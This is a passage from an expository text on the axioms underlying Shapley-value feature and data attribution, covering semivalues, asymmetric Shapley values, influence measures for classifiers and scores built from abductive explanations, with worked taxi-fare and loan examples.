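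Efficiency fails if one runs the model again each time a worth appears in the formula, because the marginal contributions no longer telescope. With two symptoms, the formula adds the worth of the first symptom alone when computing that symptom's credit and subtracts it when computing the second's, each time with a weight of one half. If one run gives 0.8 and the other 0.6, the credits miss the total by 0.1.

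Symmetry and the null-player axiom still hold, but only for measured effects. If two symptoms show the same measured effect in every coalition, they get equal credit, and if a symptom shows no measured effect in any coalition, it gets none. Naudot and colleagues state these conditions openly and don't suggest that they are likely to be met. The conditions will seldom hold exactly when the answers are random. A symptom that the model ignores will usually get some small credit from noise alone, and a reader can't tell that from a small real effect.

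Naudot and colleagues' remedy is to run each coalition once, store the result and reuse it. The worths are then fixed, so efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom all hold. This also reduces the number of runs for ten symptoms from 10,240 to 1,024. Averaging several fresh runs at each step makes the credits more stable but doesn't restore efficiency, because two averages of the same coalition still differ. Storing and reusing one average per coalition would make the credits more stable and restore efficiency. The remaining drawback is that the credits belong to one set of sampled answers, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is less random than it is. They set additivity aside because they never add games together. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the uniqueness proof needs additivity, so the three axioms they check don't uniquely determine the Shapley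 value.

Rerunning takes a lot of computation when the players are themselves language models working as a team. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds the game from a single completed run. The method turns the exchange between the agents into a graph of which pieces of content supported which others, and derives each coalition's worth from that graph. Given the graph, the axioms determine the credits uniquely. But the method relies on another language model as the judge, so there is more reason to question the judge's decisions than the axioms.

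## Choosing the axioms and seeing which measure they force

The four axioms uniquely determine the credits for a given game, so anyone who wants different credits from the same game has to give up an axiom. Economists accepted the axioms for reasons that mostly concern people dividing money, and some of those reasons apply better than others to features and training data.

### Efficiency

Efficiency makes sense for a shared taxi because the driver is owed the full fare of 10. The case for it is just as strong when data owners share a model's revenue. If their credits add up to less than the revenue, some of the money is left unassigned, and if they add up to more, there isn't enough money to pay them.

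Features aren't paid, but efficiency makes their attributions account for the whole gap between one applicant's score and the score with no features known, which in most games is the average score. Kumar and colleagues read such an attribution as an answer to the question "why this output rather than the average one?" They object that the average may not be an output anyone would expect. For example, a model that outputs only 0 or 1 may have an average of 0.24.

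Efficiency matters less when the scores are only used to rank the players, because a ranking doesn't require the scores to add up to a particular total. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that researchers often regard the axiom as redundant for ranking, and cite experiments in which measures that violate it did better.

Those measures are the semivalues. They keep linearity and symmetry, and they satisfy two further conditions. If a player adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition, that player gets $c$ and nobody else's credit changes, which includes the null-player axiom as the case $c=0$. And a player who never lowers any coalition's worth never gets negative credit. Every measure that meets these conditions has the form

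$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_{|S|}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],\qquad p_s=\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}\,d\mu(t),$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1.

To see where the weights come from, suppose that each of the other players turns up independently with probability $t$. Then $t^{s}(1-t)^{n-s-1}$ is the chance that player $i$ arrives to find exactly the coalition $S$, of size $s$. A semivalue is the player's expected marginal contribution on arrival, and $\mu$ describes how likely each $t$ is. If every $t$ is equally likely, the result is the Shapley value, and no other $\mu$ satisfies efficiency. Fixing $t$ at one half gives every coalition the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. This is the Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who used it in 1965 to criticize weighted voting. Fixing $t$ at 1 means that everyone else is always there, which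 gives the leave-one-out value. (Beta Shapley values, a family designed for training data, use other distributions.)

In the taxi, passenger 2's Banzhaf value is the plain average of her four marginal contributions, $(7+4+0+0)/4=2.75$.

| Measure | Weight on a coalition of 0, 1 or 2 others | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
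| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 5.75 | 9.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each passenger's Banzhaf charge is 0.25 less than their Shapley charge. The two measures differ only on pieces of the game that involve three or more players. In a piece worth 1 that needs $k$ players, the Shapley value gives each of them $1/k$ and the Banzhaf value gives each $1/2^{k-1}$. The shortfall is small in the taxi example, but for a model that outputs 1 only when ten features are all present, the Banzhaf values add up to about 0.02 instead of 1.

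Scaling the Banzhaf charges up to total 10 gives about 0.81, 2.97 and 6.22. But the scaling factor differs from game to game, so the rescaled measure is no longer additive.

Efficiency fixes the total, but the weights it selects also affect how players compare. Passengers 1 and 2 tie under the leave-one-out value, while under the Shapley value one pays three times as much as the other. An example that Kumar and colleagues take from the philosopher Peter Lipton shows why someone might prefer the tie. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings if it is kept at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. Lipton argued that, for a beetle with both mutations, the temperature is the better explanation because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues conclude that dividing the outcome among all three causes is at odds with how people explain things. If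 a coalition is worth 1 when it contains the temperature and at least one mutation, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The leave-one-out value gives the temperature 1 and the mutations nothing, which matches Lipton's answer. So the objection applies to the Shapley weights, not to all numerical attributions. However, someone reading the leave-one-out values might conclude that a beetle with neither mutation would also grow long wings.

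### Symmetry

Economists accept symmetry because two people who contribute the same amount shouldn't get different shares just because their names differ. But the game may leave out a relevant difference between them. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) makes this argument about features that carry the same information. If one is known to cause the other, an analyst might want to credit only the cause, but symmetry requires equal credit for both.

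Their measure keeps the average over arrival orders but lets the analyst choose how much weight $w(\pi)$ each order gets:

$$\phi_i^{w}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

Marginal contributions still telescope within each order, so efficiency holds for any weights that sum to 1. The null-player axiom and linearity also still hold. Frye and colleagues describe two ways to choose the weights. The distal approach uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and the proximate approach uses only orders in which effects come first.

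The salary model that uses only seniority shows the difference. There is 20,000 to divide between the degree and seniority, and knowing about the degree alone raises the expected output by 10,000. If education comes first, each gets 10,000. If seniority comes first, it gets the full 20,000 and the degree gets nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the degree 5,000. This is the wrong figure both for an analyst who wants the degree's full effect, including the promotions it led to, which is 10,000, and for one who wants its effect on people of equal seniority, which is zero.

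Frye and colleagues tested the distal approach on a neural network that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, and gave equal weight to every order that did this. They averaged the credits over many people, so each feature's credit is a share of the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, at about 3% of the accuracy. This is because sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and it gets the credit for the information it shares with them when it comes before them in the order.

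They use a version of the proximate approach to look for discrimination. Suppose men and women apply to different university departments, and some departments are harder to get into. If the auditor accepts the choice of department as a legitimate influence on admission, department goes before gender in every order. Gender then gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known.

Without symmetry, the axioms don't select a single measure. Frye and colleagues write that their family is the only one that satisfies the other three axioms (efficiency, linearity and null player), but the theorem behind this claim, published by Robert Weber in 1988, also assumes monotonicity. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* explains this extra condition, which says that if no player ever lowers a coalition's worth, no player gets negative credit. Without it, the weights on the orders of players can be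 negative. With two players, for example, the order 1, 2 could have a weight of 2 and the order 2, 1 a weight of −1. All three axioms would still hold, but in a game worth 1 only when both players are present, player 1 would get −1 and player 2 would get 2.

Coming first can also reduce a player's credit. An early player gets the credit when the players are substitutes, but the last player gets all of it when the result requires every player. The fraud model outputs 12 only when two independent, rare warning signs, A and B, are both present, so placing A before B gives B nearly all of the 12. A distal order can therefore deny credit to a root cause that works only in combination with a later cause.

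The same applies to softer preferences. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* lets the analyst combine strict rules about order with a weight for each player, which might reflect doubts about where a data owner's records came from. A larger weight makes a player more likely to arrive late. Suppose two owners have weights of 3 and 1, so the first arrives last three times in four. If their datasets are copies, worth 8 separately or together, the first owner gets 2 and the second gets 6. If the datasets are worthless apart but worth 8 together, the first owner gets 6 and the second gets 2. A larger weight therefore reduces a player's credit for duplicate data and increases it for complementary data. The paper recommends varying one player's weight with the others fixed, to see whose credit depends heavily on such judgments.

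Giving up both efficiency and symmetry lets the weight on a marginal contribution depend on which players are in the coalition and which player is joining. The resulting measures are called probabilistic values. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that they all still satisfy linearity and the null-player axiom.

### The null-player axiom

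Economists usually defend the null-player axiom by arguing that people shouldn't be paid for contributing nothing. Without it, one could average the Shapley value with equal division, which gives taxi charges of about 2.17, 3.17 and 4.67 and satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity. If a fourth person gets out before the taxi leaves, that person would owe 1.25 under the same rule.

That is absurd for a taxi but can be reasonable for other projects. Several hospitals might pay to collect records before anyone knows whose records will improve the model. A hospital whose data turns out to be useless has still spent money and shared the risk, so the hospitals might sensibly agree in advance on a minimum payment for each. The axiom would forbid this unless the game counts the cost of taking part. Features have no costs to repay, and crediting an unused one would mislead the reader.

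*Camels, Dummy, and the Importance of Context* uses the dummy axiom as its main example of how an axiom can fail to be meaningful in practice. One difficulty in machine learning is that the axiom covers only features that add exactly nothing, so it doesn't limit the credit given to a feature that changes the output by a thousandth of a point. The Shapley value does keep that credit tiny, because it averages the feature's marginal contributions, which are all tiny, but this guarantee also depends on the other axioms.

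### Additivity

Additivity is the most disputed of the four axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and credit the remarks to Osborne and Rubinstein's *A course in game theory* (1994). Game theorists had already used the second phrase in the 1950s about Shapley's original list of three axioms. They argued that people won't generally play a combined game as if it were two separate games. New alliances may become possible, so a player's prospects in the combined game needn't equal the sum of their prospects in the separate games.

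This objection concerns strategy, so it has more force for data owners than for features. Two companies that negotiate over two models at once may well bargain differently than they would over each separately, but features such as income and age don't bargain at all. When a bank adds the outputs of two models, the marginal game for the total is the sum of the games for the two models. The sum has a clear meaning in this case, although Kumar and colleagues doubt that a sum of games has much meaning in general.

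Kumar and colleagues also give a rule that satisfies the other axioms but not additivity. It gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among the other players. (Their printed formula divides by the number of null players, but the rule works only if it divides by the number of other players.) In the taxi example, it charges everyone 3.33. In a linear model where income adds 9 to an applicant's score and age adds 1, it gives each feature 5. Even a feature that adds a thousandth of a point gets a full share. They conclude that game-based attributions seem to need additivity to reveal anything useful about additive models.

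Their model that multiplies independent, zero-mean features is a bigger problem for the Shapley value. When missing features are averaged over, only the full coalition has nonzero worth, so each of the $d$ features gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. Inputs of 10 and 1 give an output of 10 and a credit of 5 for each feature, and so do inputs of 1,000 and 0.01.

Kumar and colleagues discuss this under the heading of additivity, but dropping additivity wouldn't help. The players are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry requires equal credits, and efficiency then fixes them at 5. Every semivalue makes them equal too. The information about size is lost earlier, when the model is turned into a game by replacing missing features with their averages. It also isn't obvious that the input of 10 deserves more credit than the input of 1. Replacing either with zero removes the whole output, and a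 one-unit increase adds 1 to the output if made to the larger input and 10 if made to the smaller. But in this game, any measure that satisfies efficiency and symmetry will mislead a reader who expects large credits to mark unusually large inputs.

### Reaching the Shapley value without additivity

Defenders of the Shapley value can reasonably reply to doubts about additivity that they don't need it. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition often called marginality. Marginality requires that a player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games get the same credit in both. Lundberg and Lee relied on Young's result when they justified SHAP in 2017.

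The taxi example shows how the proof works. Passenger 1 adds 3 to the cost of an empty taxi and nothing to the cost of one that already has passengers. She makes the same contributions in a simpler game, G, where her solo ride costs 3 and every other coalition travels free. By marginality, her charge must be the same in both games. The charges in G must add up to zero, so her charge follows from what the other two pay there.

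Passenger 2 changes the cost in G only by joining passenger 1 when no one else is present, which saves 3. She makes the same contributions in another game, H, where passengers 1 and 2 together are worth −3 and every other coalition is worth nothing. Passenger 3 changes the worth in H only by joining the other two, which adds 3. He makes the same contributions in a game worth 3 when all three are present and nothing otherwise. Everybody is interchangeable in that game, so each gets 1, and passenger 3 therefore also gets 1 in H. The total in H is zero and the other two are interchangeable, so they get −0.50 each. Passenger 2 must then get −0.50 in G, and the same argument gives −0.50 to passenger 3. That leaves passenger 1 with a charge of 1, which is her Shapley value.

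The proof never adds two games together, though it does use hypothetical games. Marginality is also a strong condition, because it requires a player's credit to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. This seems reasonable for features, since a reader who sees a number next to "income" will take it to describe what income does. Marginality also rules out splitting the total equally among non-null players. That rule cuts income's credit from 9 to 5 when age also has an effect, even though income always adds 9 to the linear model's score.

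In 1980, Roger Myerson found an even shorter list, consisting of efficiency and balanced contributions. Balanced contributions requires that, for any two players, the first player's credit changes by the same amount when the second leaves as the second's does when the first leaves. Under the Shapley value, if passenger 1 stays at home, passengers 2 and 3 pay 3.50 and 6.50. If passenger 2 stays at home, passengers 1 and 3 pay 1.50 and 8.50. Passenger 2's presence therefore lowers passenger 1's charge from 1.50 to 1, and passenger 1's presence lowers passenger 2's charge by the same 0.50, from 3.50 to 3. Passengers 2 and 3 each save the other 2.50.

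These two conditions are enough because balanced contributions fixes the difference between any two players' credits once the credits in smaller groups are known, and efficiency fixes the total. We can therefore calculate the credits for solo rides first, then for larger and larger groups up to the full taxi. The two conditions also imply symmetry, and every game in the argument consists of real fares. Wiese (2010), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, covers both Young's and Myerson's results.

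Balanced contributions means that either of two data owners would lose the same amount if the other left. This condition makes particular sense for data owners because they can threaten to withdraw. Features can't, so for them it is only about consistency when an analyst removes one from the calculation.

### Models with several outputs

Many models predict several things at once. A medical model might use the same blood measurements to estimate the biological ages of the brain, heart and liver. Analysts usually compute Shapley values for each output separately. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) asked whether this practice is required by the axioms or is just a habit.

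When a model has several outputs, a coalition's worth is a list of numbers, one for each output, and so is a player's credit. The axioms then require the credit for each output to be computed separately. The usual uniqueness proof still works, with the members of each simple game sharing its worth equally, output by output. Suppose a model makes one estimate for the heart and another for the liver. A measure must violate at least one axiom if a blood measurement's credit for the liver estimate depends on its effect on the heart estimate.

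Efficiency for lists already requires the credits for each output to add up separately, which makes this result less surprising. It matters to someone who wants a single number for each blood measurement. One way to get that number is to choose weights for the organs and explain the weighted sum of the outputs. By linearity, each measurement's credit is then the same weighted sum of its separate credits. The axioms don't determine how much the liver should count relative to the heart. If a measurement raises one estimate by three years and lowers another by three, equal weights give it a credit of zero, even though it affects both.

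### Attribution without linearity

Li and colleagues take the opposite approach to Young's and deliberately give up linearity. They are interested in ranking players. To score a ranking, they start with an empty group, add players from the highest credit to the lowest, and sum the group's worth after each addition. A ranking scores well if its top players raise the worth quickly.

Li and colleagues found two four-player games in which the Shapley value gives the best possible ranking, but for the sum of the two games it gives the worst possible one. Ranking the players 4, 2, 1, 3 scores 0 for the sum, while the Shapley ranking scores −30. A random search found this example instantly, so such cases aren't rare among games with arbitrary worths, though they may be less common in real models.

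They also prove that one can alter any game with three or more players so that its Shapley values stay the same but its best ranking changes substantially. They blame linearity, because it means that a change that has no effect on the credits in one game has no effect in any other. Giving up linearity can't remove this weakness entirely, because any rule that reduces the worths of all the coalitions to one credit per player will treat many different games alike.

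Their alternative starts from another way to understand the Banzhaf value. Suppose the taxi company wants a simple price list with a flat charge plus a fixed amount for each passenger. The list that minimizes the total squared difference from the actual fares over all eight coalitions has a flat charge of 2.50 and adds 0.75, 2.75 and 5.75 for the three passengers, which are their Banzhaf values. Li and colleagues replace the square with another power $p$, which changes how heavily large differences count. For any $p$ above 1, the resulting measure keeps symmetry and the null-player axiom, but with more than two players it is linear only when $p=2$.

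They compared six nonlinear measures with eleven semivalues on tree models for twelve datasets. The best nonlinear measure beat the best semivalue on ten of the twelve. On a letter-recognition dataset the score rose from 1.85 to 2.59, but on several others the gain was 1% or less. No measure was best on every dataset. Choosing $p=5$ in advance would have beaten the best semivalue on eight datasets, which is encouraging but not decisive.

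One of the six measures, the egalitarian least core, gives up only linearity and keeps efficiency. It picks the most equal of the divisions that minimize the largest shortfall of any coalition. The taxi example shows a drawback of giving up linearity. The players get 0, 3.50 and 6.50 if the numbers are gains to share, but pay 3, 3.50 and 3.50 if they are costs. A linear measure gives the same division either way. Before using a nonlinear measure, a bank would have to decide whether its model's score measures creditworthiness or risk, because reversing the sign could change which features look important.

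### What the axioms are for

Additivity, marginality and balanced contributions compare different games, while efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom each apply to one game at a time. The economist William Thomson calls the first kind relational and the second punctual. In the taxi game, no two passengers are interchangeable and nobody is a null player, so any three charges that add up to 10 satisfy these punctual axioms. We narrow the choice to 1, 3 and 6 by judging how the answer for this taxi should relate to the answers for other games.

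Thomson thinks the purpose of the axiomatic method is to find out which properties are compatible and which rules satisfy each combination of them. A theorem that singles out one rule is only part of that work. On this view, the semivalues and the asymmetric values are as much a result of the method as the Shapley value is, and someone choosing a measure should check what each axiom excludes before accepting it.

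In *Axioms Should Explain Solutions*, Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist who works on fair division, argues that economists often choose axioms from the designer's point of view, but that in real applications axioms should mainly help explain the outcome to the people it affects. He considers fair division a success by this standard and voting a failure so far. Endriss (2025) also considers the axiomatic method relevant to explaining why a collective decision is the right one, since axioms motivate the mechanisms that produce decisions. The argument from Young's axioms that passenger 1 owes exactly 1 is an explanation of this sort, though most passengers would find it too long.

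Balanced contributions does well by Procaccia's standard when the players are data owners, because one can tell an owner that her partner would lose as much if she left as she would if he left. The uniqueness theorem in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* does worse. Its conditions include that the probability of an arrival order factors in a particular way, and that equal weights make all permitted orders equally likely. These conditions identify the formula, and the first helps with computation, but they would do little to explain to an owner why she received 2 and her partner received 6.

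In feature attribution, the players are the features, and the person who needs the explanation isn't one of them. An applicant refused a loan can understand efficiency, because the listed amounts add up to the difference between her score and the average. Additivity is harder to explain to her, since it concerns how her attribution would combine with one for a second model she may never have heard of. It's more useful to the bank's engineers, who can use it to check a large ensemble one tree at a time.

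*Camels, Dummy, and the Importance of Context* warns that theorems built on axioms irrelevant to their setting can damage both the theory and its standing with practitioners. *The Role of Characterizations in Market Design* observes that economists can often write a particular industry's constraints as axioms too. A lender, for example, could require that whenever a feature is given as the main reason for a refusal, some realistic change to that feature would have led to an approval. None of Shapley's four axioms guarantees that such a change exists.

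## Writing new axioms for classifiers instead of borrowing them

Some researchers have started from a classifier and asked which axioms make sense for it, instead of borrowing axioms for dividing money. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) wanted to know which features mattered to a classifier they could observe but not inspect, such as a credit agency's. They call a feature influential if changing it tends to change the outcome.

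In an ordinary game, a player is either in a coalition or out of it. A feature can take several values, which Datta and colleagues call states. Age might have three states and language two. An input has one state for each feature, and a data set is a collection of inputs with the classifier's output for each. No feature is absent from an input, so nobody has to decide what the model would output without one. If every feature has two states and the data contain every combination, this is an ordinary game, with one state meaning "present" and the other "absent".

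They drop efficiency, so the influences need not sum to a fixed total, and begin with three axioms. Symmetry now requires that influence stay the same when the features are renamed and when the states of a feature are renamed, such as by coding "yes" as 0 instead of 1. The dummy axiom gives zero influence to a feature if changing it alone never changes the output anywhere in the data. Additivity requires that if we add the outputs of two classifiers, the influences add too.

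### Why additivity forces every influence to zero

These three axioms together give every feature zero influence in every data set. To see why, suppose a loan application has two features: income, which is low, middle or high, and whether the applicant has a guarantor.

One lender approves only middle-income applicants with a guarantor. Let $c$ be the influence of the guarantor feature on its decisions. A second lender approves only middle-income applicants without a guarantor. Swapping the guarantor feature's labels "yes" and "no" turns the first lender's rule into the second's, so by symmetry the feature's influence on the second lender's decisions is also $c$. The sum of the two rules approves every middle-income applicant, with or without a guarantor, so the guarantor feature is a dummy in that sum and its influence is zero. Additivity then gives $2c=0$, so $c=0$.

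The same argument works for income, using three lenders instead of two. It also works for any rule that approves exactly one combination of states. Every other rule is a weighted sum of such rules, so by additivity its influences are all zero too. Datta and colleagues prove this for any number of features and states.

Additivity requires opposite effects to cancel, so one must be positive and the other negative. Symmetry over states rules this out, because "a guarantor helps" and "a guarantor hurts" are the same rule with the labels swapped. The Shapley value avoids the problem because "present" and "absent" aren't interchangeable, so joining a coalition can raise or lower its worth. Datta and colleagues note that measuring the influence of a single state, such as being female, instead of the influence of gender also removes the problem, making additivity possible again.

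### Counting flips

For whole features, they replace additivity with the disjoint-union axiom, which combines data instead of outputs. Let $W$ be a set of approved inputs, and let $L$ and $L'$ be two sets of rejected inputs with no members in common. The axiom requires

$$\phi_i(W,L)+\phi_i(W,L')=\phi_i(W,L\cup L'),$$

and the same with approved and rejected inputs exchanged.

Applying the axiom repeatedly breaks a data set into pairs of one approved and one rejected input. If the two inputs differ in some feature other than $i$, the pair contains no case in which $i$ alone changed, so $i$ is a dummy there and gets zero. If they differ only in $i$, symmetry requires the influence to be the same for every such pair. The influence of feature $i$ is therefore proportional to the number of pairs in which changing $i$ alone flips the outcome. Datta and colleagues write this as

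$$\chi_i=\sum_{a\in B}\;\sum_{b:\,(a_{-i},b)\in B}\left|v(a_{-i},b)-v(a)\right|,$$

where $B$ is the data set, $v$ is the output (1 or 0), and $(a_{-i},b)$ is the input $a$ with feature $i$ changed to $b$. The sum counts each pair twice, once from each end. This is harmless because the axioms determine the measure only up to a constant factor.

Now suppose a lender makes these six decisions:

| Income | No guarantor | Guarantor |
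|---|---|---|
| Low | Refused | Refused |
| Middle | Refused | Approved |
| High | Approved | Approved |

We find the guarantor's influence by comparing the two decisions in each row. Only the middle row contains a flip, so $\chi=2$. For income, we compare the decisions within each column. The high-income decision differs from the other two when there is no guarantor, and the low-income decision differs from the other two when there is one. This gives four flips, so $\chi=8$.

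The counts depend on how finely the lender divides a feature into states. If the lender splits "high" into "high" and "very high" and approves both, income's influence rises from 8 to 14, even though every applicant gets the same decision as before. The counts also depend on which applicants are in the data. If we delete the middle-income applicant without a guarantor, the guarantor's influence drops to zero, since no remaining pair shows its effect. The dummy axiom therefore treats a feature whose effect doesn't appear in the data the same as one that has no effect.

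When every feature has two states and the data are complete, the flips correspond to the coalitions whose outcome a player changes by joining. If joining never turns a success into a failure, $\chi$ is twice the raw Banzhaf index, which is the number of these coalitions. In the fraud model that needs both warning signs, each sign changes the outcome only when the other is present, so each has a raw index of 1 and a $\chi$ of 2.

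Datta and colleagues also study linear classifiers, which approve an input when a weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold. If inputs are spread evenly over the same range for every feature, a feature with a larger weight in absolute value has at least as much influence as one with a smaller weight. But increasing one feature's weight can reduce its influence. With a single feature $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, and approval when $wx\geq q$, the influence is $2\frac{q}{w}\left(1-\frac{q}{w}\right)$. It is greatest at $w=2q$, when the classifier approves half of the inputs. If $w$ is much larger, the classifier approves almost every input, so changing $x$ rarely changes the decision.

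### The test on Google's advertisements

Datta and colleagues tested their approach on Google's display advertising, whose algorithm they couldn't see. In each of 100 rounds, they opened twelve fresh browsers and gave each a random profile on Google's ad settings page. A profile had a gender (male or female), one of three age bands, and a language (English or Spanish). Each browser then loaded the BBC News page ten times, five seconds apart. All the browsers ran on one machine, so location and hardware stayed the same.

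The 1,200 simulated users received 32,451 advertisements, 763 of them distinct. The analysis kept the 55 that appeared more than 100 times. How often an advertisement appears isn't a yes-or-no outcome, so the analysis used a version of the measure that adds up distances between outcomes instead of counting flips. This version needs further axioms, including one that makes the influence in a two-input data set proportional to the distance between the outcomes.

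Across all 55 advertisements together, language had an influence of 0.141, gender 0.124 and age 0.120, and Datta and colleagues conclude that none of the three was strong. They then measured influence on each advertisement separately. The highest figure was 0.167, for the effect of language on a Spanish-language advertisement that Google showed only to browsers set to Spanish. Language's influence averaged 0.033, and the highest figures for gender and age were both about 0.07.

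The test shows that the measure can find a large, predictable effect. Datta and colleagues call their results "illustrative rather than informative". The gender figure of 0.07 would matter more to someone looking for discrimination, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how large an influence chance alone would produce.

### Measuring influence without access to the model

The researchers in the advertising study avoided missing comparisons by creating all the profiles themselves. Ordinary records rarely contain two people who differ in only one feature. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, point out that in a set of 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces, the flip count is zero for every feature because no two photographs differ in just one of their 2,304 pixels. Quantitative input influence, which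 applies the Shapley value to a game that randomizes feature values, avoids this problem by querying the model on artificial inputs, which is impossible for someone who has only a list of past decisions.

Sliwinski and colleagues therefore write six axioms for explaining one decision from the data alone. Four are fairly technical:

- Adding the same amount to everyone's values changes no influence.
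- Rotating or reflecting the data rotates or reflects the influences with it.
- Small changes in the data cause only small changes in influence.
- Exchanging the two labels changes nothing.

The fifth axiom is monotonicity. Suppose a bank refused a 30-year-old applicant and we want to know whether age counted against her. Finding an older applicant whom the bank also refused must not weaken the evidence that age counted against her, and finding an older applicant whom the bank approved must not strengthen that evidence. The last axiom, non-bias, requires every feature's expected influence to be zero if coin tosses decide every label except the one being explained.

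The measures that satisfy all six axioms have the form

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}s(x,y)\,\alpha(\lVert y-x\rVert)\,(y-x),$$

where $s(x,y)$ is 1 if $x$ and $y$ received the same decision and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is any non-negative function of the distance between them. The result is a list of influences that points towards similar decisions and away from different ones. Take $\alpha(d)=1/d^2$ for the 30-year-old. A refused 40-year-old adds $10/100=0.1$ to the influence of age, an approved 50-year-old subtracts $20/400=0.05$, and an approved 20-year-old adds 0.1. The total is 0.15, so the data suggest that being older makes refusal more likely.

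The borrowed dummy axiom is missing here because nobody can check, without the model, whether changing a feature would have changed the decision. Non-bias is a much weaker substitute. Sliwinski and colleagues show the consequence using 398,684 arrest records from Chicago, where the police scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The scoring algorithm used eight attributes, which did not include race or sex. In one of their two printed examples, race still has an influence of about 39, compared with 22 for the person's narcotics arrest, which the algorithm did use. They acknowledge that establishing that race isn't an input requires access to the model.

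Their measures also need many similar cases. For a photograph of a tilted face, neither their measures nor the two rival measures they tried gave a meaningful explanation. The rotation axiom also has a drawback, because it treats all features as distances on a common scale. Recording age in decades instead of years changes how far apart people are, which can change the influence of every other feature. The axiom of affine scale invariance, used to justify baseline Shapley, rules out this kind of dependence on units.

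### Scores from minimal sufficient reasons

Someone who can inspect the whole model can ask for guarantees instead of evidence from past decisions. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are. Removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A decision can have many such explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 22-year-old who applies for a real-estate loan with a credit score of 0 and 50,000 in the bank. The lender refuses him, and under its rules the refusal has three explanations: {age, credit score}, {age, bank balance} and {bank balance, credit score, purpose}.

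Biradar and colleagues use three ways to combine such explanations into one score per feature. The Holler–Packel index is the number of explanations that contain the feature. The Deegan–Packel index gives each explanation one point and splits it equally among its features. Both indices come from the study of voting power. The Responsibility index is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation containing the feature.

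| Feature | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Credit score | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Bank balance | 2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. The lists for Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel share three: symmetry, a score of zero for features in no explanation, and minimal monotonicity. Under minimal monotonicity, a feature's score can't fall when it gains explanations and keeps the old ones, and it stays the same if the feature's explanations stay the same. The two lists differ only in what the scores must add up to, which is the number of explanations (here 3) for Deegan–Packel and the sum of their sizes (here 7) for Holler–Packel.

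The new axioms exclude efficiency with a fixed total because it conflicts with symmetry and minimal monotonicity. Suppose a decision has one explanation, {1, 2}, and the scores must add up to 1. By symmetry, features 1 and 2 get one half each. Now suppose another decision has two explanations, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Features 1 and 2 have the same explanations as before, so minimal monotonicity gives them one half each again. The same reasoning gives features 3 and 4 one half each, so the scores add up to 2 instead of the required 1.

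This is also the best reason for ruling out the Shapley value, which would give each of the four features one quarter. Biradar and colleagues instead rule it out because computing it requires the worth of coalitions that aren't minimal explanations. But a coalition is sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal explanation, so the list of minimal explanations determines the worth of every coalition.

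The scores don't sum to a fixed total, but they are harder to manipulate. Biradar and colleagues tested them on models rigged, using a method from Slack and co-authors, to hide their use of race with decoy features. On criminal-risk records from Florida, all three indices ranked race first for at least 84% of people. SHAP did so for 42%, and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, never put race in its top three. The Responsibility index separated race from the decoys less well than this suggests, since it also ranked each of two decoy features first for about 60% of people, counting ties.

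Finding explanations with these guarantees is also computationally intractable for most kinds of model. And because an explanation must hold whatever values the other features take, it may include features that are needed only to rule out impossible inputs.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object that sufficiency is all or nothing. Fixing some features may rule out nearly every way of changing the decision and still count for no more than fixing none. They instead use contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can be altered to change the decision. They weight each set by the number of decision-changing inputs it covers. A coalition's worth is the total weight of the sets it shares a feature with, divided by the number of sets.

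In the example with three features, the sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have weights 1, 4 and 2. The Shapley value splits each weight equally between the two features in the set. After dividing by three, feature 1 gets $\tfrac13(\tfrac12+\tfrac42)=\tfrac56$, feature 2 gets $\tfrac12$ and feature 3 gets 1. The Banzhaf values are the same here and would differ only if larger sets also had nonzero weights.

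All of Shapley's axioms hold for this game, including efficiency. Huang and colleagues' monotonicity axiom compares two features within one decision rather than one feature across decisions, so it doesn't conflict with a fixed total. They also require a feature to get a nonzero score exactly when it appears in some minimal explanation, a requirement SHAP can violate.

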